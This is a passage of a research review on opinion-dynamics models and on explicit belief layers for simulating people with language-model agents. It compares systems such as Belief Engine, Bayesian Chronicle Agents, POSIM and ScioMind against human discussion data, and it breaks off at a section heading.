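*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) gives an example with three people in a row, each of whom gives equal weight to their own opinion and those of their immediate neighbours. Suppose their opposition to the street cameras, on a scale from 0 to 1, starts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. After one round their scores are 0.35, 0.53 and 0.70, and eventually all three settle on 0.53. The middle person has the most influence. Their starting opinion has a weight of 3/7 in the final one, and the other two starting opinions have a weight of 2/7 each.

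Most connected groups end up in full agreement under this rule, but plenty of real groups stay divided. Robert Abelson, who studied such models in the 1960s, asked "what on earth one must assume" to get lasting division out of them. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, give one answer, which is that whatever formed a person's first opinion continues to act on it during the discussion. In the usual version of their model,

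x_i (new) = λ_i × Σ_j w_ij × x_j + (1 − λ_i) × u_i

Here u_i is the person's initial opinion and λ_i is their susceptibility to others. With λ_i = 1 the person only averages opinions, and with λ_i = 0 their opinion never changes. If all three neighbours have a susceptibility of 0.5, their opinions move closer together but settle at about 0.31, 0.52 and 0.77, so they never agree.

The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes u_i as a person's fixed private opinion and x_i as the opinion they express in public. Unlike many models of this kind, the Friedkin–Johnsen model has some support from experiments with small and medium-size groups.

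Neither model represents what people say. The others move by the same amount whether the neighbour at 0.9 gives an excellent argument or a terrible one. A language model can read the argument, which is the main reason to combine it with models like these.

### How Belief Engine turns arguments into a stance

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, built agents that debate a single proposition. Each time an agent receives a message, the program goes through five steps:

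1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and labels each one as for or against the proposition. Anecdotes and rhetorical questions count too.
2. A scorer rates each claim's strength from 0 to 1. This can be a language model or a small classifier trained on people's ratings of argument quality. If the claim closely resembles one already in memory on the same side, only the stronger of the two stays active.
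3. The program stores every claim with its source. It keeps the inactive ones for inspection, but they no longer affect the agent.
4. A formula calculates the stance from all the active claims.
5. The language model writes a reply. Its prompt contains the recent conversation, some of the strongest claims from both sides, and a description of the stance at one of ten levels of intensity.

The formula has two parts:

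L = Σ_i p_i × ln(1 + s_i × γ_i)

S = 2σ(L) − 1

For each claim i, p_i is +1 if the claim supports the proposition and −1 if it opposes it, and s_i is the claim's strength. The weight γ_i equals a setting called anchoring (a) for the "seed" arguments the agent starts with, and a setting called uptake (u) for later claims. The total L is in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour, so 0 means evenly balanced. The logistic function σ converts L into a stance S between −1 (completely against) and +1 (completely in favour).

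Suppose the proposition is that the council should take the street cameras down. An agent playing the resident starts with one seed argument, that nobody can check who watches the footage. This argument has a strength of 0.8, and anchoring is 1. A neighbour then makes two arguments for keeping the cameras, each with a strength of 0.6.

| What the agent has heard | L | Stance S |
|---|---|---|
| The seed argument only | 0.59 | 0.29 |
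| Both replies, with uptake 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Both replies, with uptake 1 | −0.35 | −0.17 |

The more open agent ends up slightly in favour of the cameras, while the other is almost undecided. Anyone can trace this difference to the two claims, each of which lowered L by 0.26 at the lower uptake and 0.47 at the higher one. The order of the claims does not affect the final stance, because the program recalculates the whole sum each time. Repetition also has little effect. When the researchers gave the program an equivalent claim three or five times, the stance did not change.

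Yang and colleagues call the rule "Bayesian-inspired", which is fair. A true Bayesian update depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false. A rating of argument quality measures neither that nor how much the argument would change a particular person's belief.

The two possible scorers also differ greatly in how well they judge an argument's strength. On 100 test arguments, the classifier's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.72, although it had been trained on the same kind of data. A language model's scores correlated at only 0.09, so they were almost useless. The language model was much better at identifying which side an argument was on, and was right for 94 of the 97 arguments from which it extracted a claim. The test items were clean, single arguments, and messages from a real chat are presumably harder.

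### Turning the two controls

The controls are useful only if the agent's replies reflect its stance. For each of ten propositions, the researchers set S to 21 different values and had GPT-5.4-mini rate the resulting replies without seeing those values. The ratings correlated with S at 0.96, though replies at the extremes were slightly milder than they should have been. No humans rated the replies.

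The next experiments varied uptake and anchoring in 15-round debates about compulsory voting. In the uptake tests, the agent began with a stance of about +0.93 and faced an opponent that argued against the proposal. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, it finished at +0.81 when uptake was 0.2 and at −0.49 when uptake was 1. With uptake held at 0.4, raising anchoring from 0.2 to 1 moved the final stance from −0.37 to +0.80. The ordering was the same with two other language models.

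The sizes were less consistent. At an uptake of 1, agents using Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B finished at −0.96 and −0.99, about twice as far from neutral as GPT-4o-mini's. One likely reason is that the agent's own new arguments also go into its memory and count as evidence, so a model that argues differently will persuade itself differently. A researcher who switches models therefore can't assume that an uptake of 0.4 still describes the same sort of person. (These tests also used an earlier version of the program, which didn't undo a claim's effect when a stronger version replaced it.)

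### More agreement than prompted agents

Yang and colleagues also compared Belief Engine with agents that update their own stances. One baseline prompts the model to reconsider its stance after every message from its opponent. The other adds retrieved arguments to the prompt. In each debate, two agents started with stances of +0.75 and −0.75 and argued for 15 rounds. Yang and colleagues ran ten debates per method on each of five topics. GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the messages, and a separate call to it judged the final positions.

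The final gap between the two sides averaged 0.53 with Belief Engine, 1.12 with self-updating, and 1.02 with self-updating plus retrieval. Belief Engine had the smallest gap on every topic, but its lead varied greatly. On whether social media does more harm than good, its gap was 0.17, against 1.45 for plain self-updating. On subsidies for journalism, it was 0.81 against 1.02.

It's hard to say whether a smaller gap is good. The result depends on the uptake, which the researchers set to 0.2, and a lower value would have left the agents further apart. Agents can also come to agree without compromising. In an earlier and smaller test, two GPT-5.4-mini agents started on opposite sides of the social media question, and the one that had opposed the proposition ended up supporting it more strongly than the other, with an average final score of 0.95 against 0.84. Yang and colleagues say that less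 disagreement isn't evidence of realism or better reasoning.

The agreement seems to come largely from splitting messages into separate claims. In a further experiment, doing this instead of storing each message whole reduced the final gap by 1.09, far more than any other part of the design. The average message contained 6.34 claims. At an uptake of 0.2 and a typical strength of 0.85, a message with that many new claims shifts L by about 1. Two such messages would move an opponent from 0.75 to about zero, if the opponent added no arguments. Under this formula, a debater who lists many points therefore has more influence. Replacing the graded strengths with one fixed value had no clear effect on the gap, so the number of arguments may matter more here than their quality.

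### Replaying 2,495 human discussions

The more important test compares the formula with people. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected discussions among 2,788 Americans in groups of four, on 107 topics such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each person privately rated their agreement on a six-point scale, exchanged a short post and chatted for four minutes with each of the other three members in turn, and then gave a new private rating.

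When Chuang and colleagues had language models play the same participants without extra training, the simulated groups converged much more than the real ones. Belief Engine's extra agreement in generated debates therefore looks less like an advantage. Fine-tuning three small models on the discussions reduced this excess convergence, but the models still differed from people in how they updated their beliefs.

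Yang and colleagues replayed 2,495 of these participants' discussions through Belief Engine without generating any new text. For each participant, the program started from their first rating, extracted claims from the messages they had received, and applied the formula. Because there were no seed arguments, anchoring multiplied the log-odds of the first rating. The researchers chose values for uptake and anchoring using four-fifths of the data and measured the error on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been held out once.

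They compared the results with two simple rules. One predicts that nobody changes their mind. The other adds a fixed multiple of the net evidence the person received to their initial stance. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which penalizes large misses more heavily than small ones. For scale, the distance between "lean disagree" and "lean agree" is 0.49.

| Participants | Number | No change | Linear rule | Belief Engine |
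|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.488 | 0.466 |
| Moved with the evidence | 542 | 0.718 | 0.689 | 0.395 |
| Moved against the evidence | 400 | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.662 |
| Didn't move | 1,379 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.006 |

Another 174 people moved after hearing weak or mixed evidence, and they count only in the first row.

Belief Engine lowers the error by about 5 percent for everyone combined. It lowers the error by 45 percent for people who followed the evidence, but that result isn't a prediction. The program uses separate settings for each group, and sorting people into groups requires knowing their final ratings. A high uptake is bound to work well for people already known to have moved in the direction of the arguments. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the groups as a diagnostic.

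Even the 5 percent may not come from the arguments. For people who moved against the evidence, the best setting had an uptake close to zero, yet it still reduced the error from 0.737 to 0.662. With so little uptake of evidence, the program can do this only by weakening the initial opinion, which pulls every rating towards the middle. This will often help, because people with extreme first ratings have more room to move inwards than outwards. The best single setting for everyone also combined a low uptake with moderate anchoring. Neither of the simple rules can pull ratings inwards, and the linear rule gave the evidence a weight of only about 0.01. A baseline that shrank the initial ratings and ignored the arguments would better test whether reading the arguments helps.

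More than half of the participants gave the same rating before and after. Among those who changed their rating after hearing clear evidence on one side, only 58 percent moved towards that side. The strength and direction of the arguments, at least as this program measures them, seem to be poor predictors of how people's ratings change in a half-hour online session. People in a citizens' assembly, who expect to listen and compromise, may respond differently.

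Final ratings also aren't enough to identify the right setting. For 958 of 2,441 participants, two different combinations of uptake and anchoring led to exactly the same final stance. In 869 of these cases, the two paths were at least 0.20 apart at some point. DEBATE has no ratings from the middle of a discussion, so it can't be used to distinguish a person whose stance barely changed from one whose stance changed and then returned.

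### Bayesian Chronicle Agents: opinions as counts

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) starts from classical opinion dynamics instead of arguments. Its agents keep a much simplified version of the identity graph from ID-RAG, which Platnick also led. In the experiments, this graph has one node, with two opposing stances and a probability for each.

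A language model expresses an agent's belief as a sentence or two. A second call to the same model, the appraiser, reads the comment and returns a number e between 0 and 1 for how strongly it supports one stance over the other. Each listener then updates two running totals, α for the first stance and β for the second:

α ← α₀ + γ(α − α₀) + e

β ← β₀ + γ(β − β₀) + (1 − e)

The belief b is α's share of the total, α / (α + β). The starting values α₀ and β₀ work like imaginary votes the agent has already counted. Their sum, κ, is the prior strength, which sets how strongly the agent resists changing its belief. The forgetting factor γ, unrelated to the γ in Belief Engine's formula, reduces the weight of older comments.

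For example, suppose two agents both start with b = 0.5 and hear a comment with e = 0.9. An agent with κ = 2 starts with one vote on each side and ends with 1.9 and 1.1, so its belief rises to 0.63. An agent with κ = 16 starts with eight votes on each side and ends with 8.9 and 8.1, so its belief rises to only 0.52.

Forgetting matters more than it might seem to. If γ is 1, nothing fades, and the comments eventually outnumber any starting votes. Both agents would drift towards 0.9 if they kept hearing the same thing, and the stubborn one would only take longer. Akbar and colleagues prove that a connected population with γ = 1 always moves towards consensus, however stubborn its members are. When γ is below 1, old comments fade but the starting votes don't. An agent that keeps hearing evidence e settles at

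b* = λ₀ × b₀ + (1 − λ₀) × e, where λ₀ = κ(1 − γ) / (κ(1 − γ) + 1)

With γ = 0.7, the value in most of the experiments, the agent with κ = 2 settles at 0.75 and the one with κ = 16 at 0.57. This is the same mixture of first opinion and outside influence as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with λ₀ as the weight on the first opinion.

This is an odd model of memory, however, because the agents never forget their first opinion but forget nearly everything said more than a few comments ago. In the experiments, each agent hears 19 comments per round and updates after every one, so by the end of a round the first comment has only about 0.2 percent of its original weight.

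### Recovering the stubbornness setting

The tests are set in Aldenvale, an invented town whose residents disagree about whether to expand rail or keep the roads. Twenty agents speak in turn for 20 rounds, and every agent hears all the others. Akbar and colleagues ran each setup five times with each of four language models.

They first checked whether the stubbornness they had set was still visible after beliefs had passed through language. For each comment, they estimated the listener's κ by working backwards through the formula from the speaker's real belief and the listener's belief before and after the comment. Using the appraiser's number instead of the speaker's real belief would have returned the right κ automatically, so any error comes from the language step. The test covered seven values of κ from 0.5 to 32 and, for each model, 266,000 instances of an agent hearing a comment.

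The estimates of κ were in the correct order for all four models. They were usually too low, because comments tend to come across as more extreme than the speaker's belief, which makes listeners seem easier to persuade. For an agent with κ = 16, the estimates were between 12 and 15. The estimates were poor for agents that were very easy to persuade, and three of the four models gave zero or slightly negative values for κ = 0.5.

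The researchers then varied stubbornness across the population. When half-open agents sat between stubborn camps at the two extremes, disagreement persisted, and each agent's final belief was close to the Friedkin–Johnsen model's prediction. R² was between 0.93 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. With forgetting turned off, the same population nearly reached consensus, as the proof requires, and R² fell to −1.1.

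### Small misreadings that add up

Populations of very pliable agents should agree on roughly their average starting belief, which was 0.50. All of the populations reached agreement, but some did not settle near 0.50.

| Model | Correlation between speaker's belief and appraiser's reading | κ recovered (true value 16) | Fit with stubborn agents (R²) | Where pliable agents agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
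| GPT-5.4 | 0.97 | 12.6 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.96 | 12.1 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 14.0 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.94 | 14.8 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

With Llama-4-Scout, an evenly divided town became almost unanimously in favour of keeping the roads. The shift came from errors in translating beliefs into comments and back. The formula does not favour roads, and the researchers had invented the town so that no model would have an opinion about it. When Llama-4-Scout wrote and read the comments, they were interpreted as somewhat more pro-road than the speaker's belief, whatever that belief was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated only the pro-road side, so a belief of 0.35 was read as 0.24. The two GPT models exaggerated both sides, and the errors mostly cancelled out.

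When agents believe whatever they hear, a small bias adds up. If misreading lowers everyone's belief by 0.02 per round, a town's average belief will fall from 0.50 to 0.10 after 20 rounds. Stubborn agents resist this because their first opinion pulls them back at every step, so the same models' fit to theory stayed high when agents were stubborn.

The correlations in the second column do not show this problem. A correlation measures whether stronger beliefs produce higher readings, so it stays the same if every reading is too low by the same amount. Tests of a belief layer should therefore also measure the average error in each direction. Belief Engine's correlation of 0.96 between stance and text has the same limitation, although that test also reported an average absolute error of 0.14.

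Akbar and colleagues had already adjusted each appraiser using 100 comments that one person rated by hand. The adjustment corrected overconfidence by pulling extreme readings towards the middle, but it treats both sides alike, so it can't remove a bias towards one of them. They also don't know whether the distortion arises when the model writes comments or when it appraises them. Having one model appraise another's comments would help to find out, but they leave that for later work.

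They present the measurement as an advantage of the design, which I think is right but incomplete. An ordinary simulation would have recorded that the town came to support roads, but not what each speaker had believed.

It also shows that a belief layer doesn't give researchers full control. The outcome depended on which company's model generated the text, even though the formula worked as designed in every run.

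### Do the agents only act out the formula?

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stance changes in Belief Engine largely reflect the update rule they chose, "by design". This applies at least as much to Bayesian Chronicle Agents. With forgetting on, each update is algebraically a Friedkin–Johnsen step, so an R² of 0.99 against the Friedkin–Johnsen prediction mainly shows that language had little effect on the arithmetic, and isn't evidence that people behave this way.

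The choice of formula can also rule out an outcome in advance. Akbar and colleagues made between 5 and 40 percent of the population permanently committed to one side, and the majority's average belief rose smoothly with the size of that minority. They prove that an update that only takes weighted averages can't produce a tipping point. Yet experiments on social conventions, which they cite, have found that a committed minority can suddenly win over a group once it reaches a critical size. The simulation would therefore miss a tipping point in a real town, however many times it was run.

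The objection is weaker as an argument for going back to plain language-model agents. Those agents also change their beliefs in some regular way, but nobody has written the rule down, and it may differ between models. A stated rule can at least be tested and found wrong. The DEBATE replay, for example, showed that one setting of uptake and anchoring does not fit everyone. A stronger test would estimate a person's uptake from one discussion, hold it fixed, and use it to predict their rating after another.

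There is also some evidence that an explicit formula can make an agent less accurate. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that forecasts events such as election results and price changes. It keeps a written belief state containing a probability, the evidence for and against, and open questions. The language model revises all of it after each search. In tests on 400 forecasting questions, keeping this record improved the scores of two Gemini models by 2 to 3 points out of 100 but didn't help GPT-5.4. Murphy also tried a version in which the model only estimated how likely the evidence was, and the new probability was calculated with Bayes' rule. The resulting probabilities were less accurate than the ones the model revised itself.

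Murphy's result is a good reason not to add a formula to a forecasting agent, which only needs to be accurate. For simulated people, the comparable test would be whether a formula predicts individual changes of mind better than the language model itself does. Yang and colleagues did not test this in their replay, because they compared Belief Engine only with simple arithmetic rules.

### What one number leaves out

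Both layers track a single proposition. An agent with a stance of 0.03 may be uninterested in the subject or torn between strong arguments, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. Belief Engine also keeps the arguments behind the stance, so a reader can check, but Bayesian Chronicle Agents keep only the two totals.

Neither layer represents trust in a particular speaker. Belief Engine applies the same uptake to every speaker, and in the replay it treats the three people a participant met as one source. In Aldenvale, all the agents hear one another equally, which rarely happens in a real town. Akbar and colleagues list this among their limitations, along with the small population, the single invented topic and the lack of human data on opinion change. A real topic would probably make translation error worse, because the models would already be biased about it.

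The two systems also update an agent's belief differently after the same remark. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure the cameras should go, and a neighbour says mildly that they probably should. A Bayesian Chronicle Agent treats the remark as a reading of, say, 0.6 and becomes less sure. Belief Engine counts it as one more argument in favour, so the agent becomes surer. The first response resembles conformity and the second resembles persuasion. People presumably do both, and neither set of experiments tests which is more common.

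Modeling the resident in the street-camera interview requires a connection between beliefs that Belief Engine lacks. If the council publishes a log of who watches the footage, the resident's main complaint no longer applies. Belief Engine would add the log as a new argument for keeping the cameras, but the old complaint would stay active at full strength because the system checks for overlap only among arguments on the same side.

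## Why social simulation has been slow to adopt explicit beliefs

Belief Engine and Bayesian Chronicle Agents appeared in 2026, seventy years after French proposed his averaging rule and three years after Smallville. In those three years, simulations grew from twenty-five agents to a million, but most still relied on the language model to update agents' opinions.

### What the large simulators do instead

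OASIS, the engine behind MiroFish's imitation social networks, can run a million agents. AgentSociety, which Piao and colleagues introduced in 2025, has run more than 10,000. In both, an agent has a profile and a record of what it has seen and done. The program puts these into a prompt, and the model writes the next post or picks the next action. In OASIS, if a post changes an agent's opinion, the change appears only in what the model writes afterwards, or in its answer if a researcher asks about it. AgentSociety also stores each agent's emotions, needs and attitudes to topics. But it updates them by prompting the model, so the model still determines how far an attitude moves.

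*SCIOMIND* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that leaving updates to the model makes it hard to identify what caused a change of opinion. The paper introduces a competing simulator, and its comparison of earlier systems isn't always right. For example, it lists Generative Agents as having no memory mechanism, though the memory stream was that system's main feature. But *POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulators in much the same way, as systems in which the model goes straight from a situation to behaviour.

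POSIM simulates Chinese social media using agents with explicit beliefs, and Zhang and colleagues report how many model calls and tokens it uses. One run simulated 46 hours of an online controversy with 1,530 agents. It took 26,295 model calls and 29 million tokens, or about 17 calls and 19,000 tokens per agent. A run on another controversy took only 6 calls and 6,700 tokens per agent, because most agents were rarely active. At the first run's rate, simulating a million agents for two days would take about 17 million calls and 19 billion tokens.

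### Agents that change their minds too often

Two studies from 2026 tested how unaided models revise opinions by pairing each human participant with a simulated one. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) replayed an earlier experiment with 341 people. Each participant rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). They then saw other people's ratings and reasons, could change their rating, and chose whom to follow. The researchers gave 12 open-weight models each participant's demographics and personality scores and took them through the same stages, with three statements per person.

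Proma and colleagues measured conformity by taking the gap between a participant's first rating and the average rating they were shown, and correlating it with the change the participant then made. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of those. For the remaining model, Qwen3-4B, the correlation was about zero.

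The set-up may have exaggerated the effect. The prompt asked each model for a rationale "explaining your update", which implies that it should update. The models also started from their own first ratings, which matched the real participants' poorly (the best correlation was 0.31), so the gap they faced often differed from the one the person had faced. Reasoning models rated the statements 1.45 on average, compared with 2.25 for people. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at recognizing the false ones, in which case their greater knowledge made them worse stand-ins for people.

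In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain to rate their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale. For each topic, the participants then read three Reddit comments and rated their view again. Six models played each participant, with that person's real first answer in the prompt so that the models did not have to guess the starting view.

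Five of the six models showed no significant bias in one direction, and their average errors ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.82 for GPT-5-mini. Llama 3.3 70B, which was biased, had an average error of 0.90. General ability was a poor predictor of accuracy, since Gemini 3 Flash, a light model, did better than GPT-5.2. It's hard to say how good an error of 0.64 is because the main comparison doesn't include a baseline that predicts nobody changes their mind.

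None of the six models reproduced the way people changed their answers. People usually kept their first answer but tended to move further than the models when they did change it, while the models made frequent small changes. The models also failed to predict which comments a person would find convincing, with the rank correlation between a model's ordering of the three comments and the person's close to zero for every model. This is a problem for any belief layer that relies on a language model to score arguments, although the participants also disagreed with one another about the comments.

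Wording affected some models in ways it didn't affect people. Gemini 3 Flash's agents lowered their support by 0.54 points on average when the thesis was that everyone should receive a basic income, but by only 0.05 when the thesis was the opposite. People shifted by 0.43 and 0.36, respectively.

In another test, the models had to guess each person's first answer from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic. All six guessed badly, and their final answers then differed significantly from people's. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each round of a long simulation starts from the errors of the last. They infer this from a single round of updating.

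Together, the studies suggest that unaided agents mainly need realistic starting opinions and more resistance to changing them. A belief layer can add that resistance fairly easily, but it needs data to provide the starting opinions.

### Cost

Few simulators have replaced the default, which needs explaining if it is this unreliable. Most of the likely obstacles are well documented, but the claim that they caused the delay is largely inference, because developers rarely explain in their papers what they left out.

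Some designs with explicit beliefs require more model calls. POSIM makes separate calls for an agent's beliefs, its motives and its plan of action. The total number of calls in each of the three published runs is a multiple of three, which is consistent with one call of each kind per turn. A design that generated the action directly would presumably need a third as many.

But explicit beliefs can take much less computation than that. *Subjective-Graph LLM Agents for Simulating Uncertainty in Classroom Social Perception* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of pupils who tell each other how well their classmates are doing at school. A formula updates each pupil's beliefs, and the language model decides how far to trust each message. The full system made about 107,000 model calls per run. Replacing the model's judgement of trust with a simple consistency formula cut this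 to about 7,500, or roughly one call per pupil per round of conversation. These per-run figures come from the paper's totals, which cover five runs of the full system and three of the simpler version. The final error rose from 0.124 to 0.131, but there were too few runs to establish that such a small difference is real.

Computing demands could explain why developers avoided elaborate reasoning modules at the scale of OASIS, but they are a weak explanation for not storing one number per agent and updating it with a line of arithmetic.

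### Missing data and undemanding tests

Individual belief data is scarce. HugAgent's interviews cost about $155 for each person in the final dataset. Pohl and colleagues report that simulations commonly give agents random starting opinions instead. POSIM infers opinions from what people posted before the simulation starts, which is cheaper but works only for people who post a lot. Zhang and colleagues collected data on 426,882 users for the run with 1,530 agents, and kept about one in 280 after filtering out inactive users and irrelevant or low-quality posts.

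However, modelers often give agents random opinions, so missing data doesn't prevent them from building explicit beliefs. Missing data probably better explains why such beliefs are unrealistic than why they are absent.

How researchers evaluate simulations seems a better explanation. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that most evaluations treat fluent, consistent text as a sign of realism. An agent can do well on them even if its beliefs are unstable or it reacts implausibly when circumstances change. Pohl and colleagues make a related complaint, that researchers usually compare simulated social media debates with mathematical models or overall patterns in human data, not with matched individuals.

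Under tests like these, a belief layer adds work without necessarily raising the score. Smallville's raters, for example, judged whether an answer suited a character and had no reason to ask how the character had reached its opinion. Developers may have responded to this incentive. That is an inference, but it fits the timing, because tests that compare simulated changes of mind with those of real individuals, such as HugAgent and the DEBATE replay, are about as recent as the systems that represent beliefs explicitly.

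A test can also err in favour of explicit beliefs. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate how coherent agents' decisions were, from 0 to 5. POSIM's design scored 4.64, a single call with step-by-step reasoning scored 3.09, and a direct answer scored 1.47. But the researchers told the rating model to look for a complete chain from perception through belief, desire and intention to action. Those are the names of POSIM's own modules, so an agent without them could hardly score well, however realistic its behaviour.

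### Emergence and competing theories

Researchers who want to explain polarization would rather not program it in. Zhang and colleagues, for example, stress that their group patterns arise "without any explicit group-level programming". This preference may have put some researchers off explicit beliefs, though this is a guess.

Some explicit belief rules settle a simulation's outcome in advance, so the objection to belief layers is partly right. But a rule for how individuals update their beliefs can still leave the group's behaviour to emerge, as it does in DeGroot's model. Leaving the rule out doesn't guarantee that the outcome will emerge from the agents' interactions either. If a language model tends to conform, a simulated society may reach agreement because of how a company trained the model.

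POSIM shows how hard it can be to tell an emergent result from one that was built in. One of its formulas moves each agent's emotions towards the average of its neighbours' emotions, and its prompts instruct the agents playing ordinary users to show herd mentality and put emotion first. Zhang and colleagues report as an emergent result that emotions became more concentrated, with their index of concentration rising from 0.41 to 0.67.

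A more serious difficulty is the lack of an agreed theory of how people change their beliefs. Proma and colleagues review research in which people ignore new information or adjust in small steps, weigh others' opinions by how much they trust them, respond to strong arguments and credible sources, discount messages they disagree with, or become more convinced of their original view. Designers who write an explicit rule have to choose among these and defend the choice, which they can avoid by leaving belief changes to the model. This probably discouraged people from writing explicit rules, though that is again an inference. The systems that have appeared since Li and colleagues' 2025 position paper haven't settled on a common rule.

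### Four recent attempts

ScioMind, POSIM and the classroom simulation make beliefs explicit in populations of agents. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) does the same for individuals deciding whether to flee a wildfire. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want.

| System | What is explicit | What changes it | Human data used as a check |
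|---|---|---|---|
| ScioMind | A number for each topic | An averaging formula, and the model's own replies | Sentiment of tweets |
| POSIM | Written opinions, character traits, six emotion scores | Mostly the model, with formulas for emotions | Overall activity, wording and networks on Weibo |
| Classroom agents | A mean and a variance for each classmate's standing | A Bayesian formula, using the model's rating of trust | Exam rankings |
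| Wildfire model | Probabilities for six connected beliefs | A trained probabilistic model | People's own ratings of those beliefs |

Only the wildfire model was checked against what individuals said they believed.

### ScioMind's anchor

ScioMind extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model. An agent's belief b about a topic lies between −1 and 1, and at each step it becomes

b (new) = (1 − ρ) × [(1 − λ) × b + λ × S] + ρ × m

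S is the influence of the agent's neighbours, weighted by trust and by how close their beliefs are to the agent's, and λ is the agent's susceptibility to that influence. The anchor m has the same role as the fixed initial opinion in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, but its value changes. The program calculates it from the agent's past beliefs, relevant memories, or both. The anchor's strength, ρ, ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 depending on personality. Less open and more conscientious agents have stronger anchors.

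If an agent's belief and anchor are both 0.4, its susceptibility is 0.5, and its neighbours' combined influence is −0.2, its belief falls to 0.12 when ρ is 0.05 but only to 0.25 when ρ is 0.5.

The closeness weighting in the formula for S can pull an agent towards a belief more neutral than anyone's in the group. For example, it pulls an agent at 0.8 whose neighbours are all at 0.4 towards 0.24. The paper's pseudocode fixes this but leaves out the agent's own current belief. If every neighbour's opinion is too distant to count, S becomes zero, and an agent with an anchor of 0.8 drops to 0.4 or lower in one step. This wouldn't happen if agents counted as their own neighbours, but the paper doesn't specify whether they do. Yang and colleagues found that agents without anchors collapsed towards neutral and attribute this to social averaging, but the formula itself may have contributed.

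The language model can also override the anchor. Its reply to each event includes new belief scores, and in a simulation of the 2024 American election, seven of the ten largest changes listed came from the agents' replies. One agent's view of healthcare affordability moved by 2.0, the full width of the scale, in a single step. The anchoring formula, which acts between replies, evidently didn't make that agent hard to persuade.

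The comparison with people is weak. In a simulated debate about the overturning of Roe v. Wade, 33 percent of the agents' messages were negative, 40 percent neutral and 27 percent positive. In a sample of real tweets, 97 percent were negative. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to safety rules that stop models from producing extreme text. Tweets are also a poor measure of belief, since people who feel strongly are more likely to post. In the election simulation, 27 of the 32 citizen agents ended up supporting the Democrats, who lost the real election. The researchers say the result isn't a prediction, and they leave calibration against opinion surveys to future work.

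### POSIM's written opinions

POSIM is based on the belief–desire–intention model, a theory of practical reasoning that the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in 1987. An agent's identity stays fixed, its psychological traits, such as a taste for gossip or a distrust of authority, change slowly, and its opinions about the current event change quickly. POSIM records each opinion with a time, a subject and a reason, so an agent's view of the street cameras would at least be stored with the reason for it, the complaint about the missing log.

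However, no rule connects the reason to the opinion. At each turn, the model reads the old beliefs, some memories and the latest posts, and writes new beliefs. A researcher can therefore see that an opinion changed and read the reason the model gave, but can't calculate what would have happened if the reason had been different. In this respect, POSIM is closer to Smallville's reflections than to a causal belief network.

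Zhang and colleagues compared POSIM with three real controversies on Weibo, a Chinese social network. In one controversy, removing the belief module lowered a score for how closely the simulated mix of rational and irrational posts matched the real one, from 0.79 to 0.71. Beliefs mattered much less for matching the rise and fall of activity over time. POSIM's activity correlated with the real activity at 0.809, and a simple simulator with no language model reached 0.808.

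These comparisons are between crowds. The researchers had the real posts of every user they simulated, so they could have checked whether each agent's opinion moved the way its user's did, but they report no such test. This matters because a government might want to act on their main practical finding, the "empathy paradox", which depends on individual agents reacting as real people would. When the researchers gave all the agents a more empathetic outlook, the share of negative emotion rose from 84 to 88 percent, but when they gave it to only 30 or 60 percent of the agents, the share fell to about 80 percent.

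### What pupils think of one another

In the classroom simulation, agents hold beliefs about other people instead of an issue. Each agent has an estimate of how well every classmate is doing, with a variance for its uncertainty. The agent can see and talk to only part of the class, based on the friends that the real pupil named in a questionnaire. This restricted view is the "subjective graph".

When a classmate passes on an estimate s, the receiver's mean μ and variance v change as follows:

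μ (new) = (μ/v + τ × s) / (1/v + τ)

v (new) = 1 / (1/v + τ)

The weight τ is the receiver's trust in the sender multiplied by the sender's stated certainty, divided by 0.09, with a minimum of 0.01. Suppose an agent rates a classmate at 0.5 with a variance of 0.04, and a friend says 0.9. The estimate rises to 0.55 if trust is 0.6 and certainty is 0.5, and to 0.62 if both are 1.

This adds a separate level of trust for each speaker, which Belief Engine and Bayesian Chronicle Agents lack. But every message lowers the variance, even if it only repeats a rumour the agent has already heard, so an agent could become very sure of something one classmate made up.

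Yang and colleagues ran the simulation for 12 real classes over six exams. Every agent learned its own result before each round of conversations, but the agents' combined ranking of the class still became less accurate. Its correlation with the exam ranking fell from 0.93 to 0.88. The researchers call this collective misperception, and it is a plausible effect of gossip. They had no record of how the real pupils ranked one another over time, though, so nobody knows whether the real classes also became more mistaken. They present the work as a study of a possible mechanism, not of what the pupils thought.

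### Beliefs checked against the people who held them

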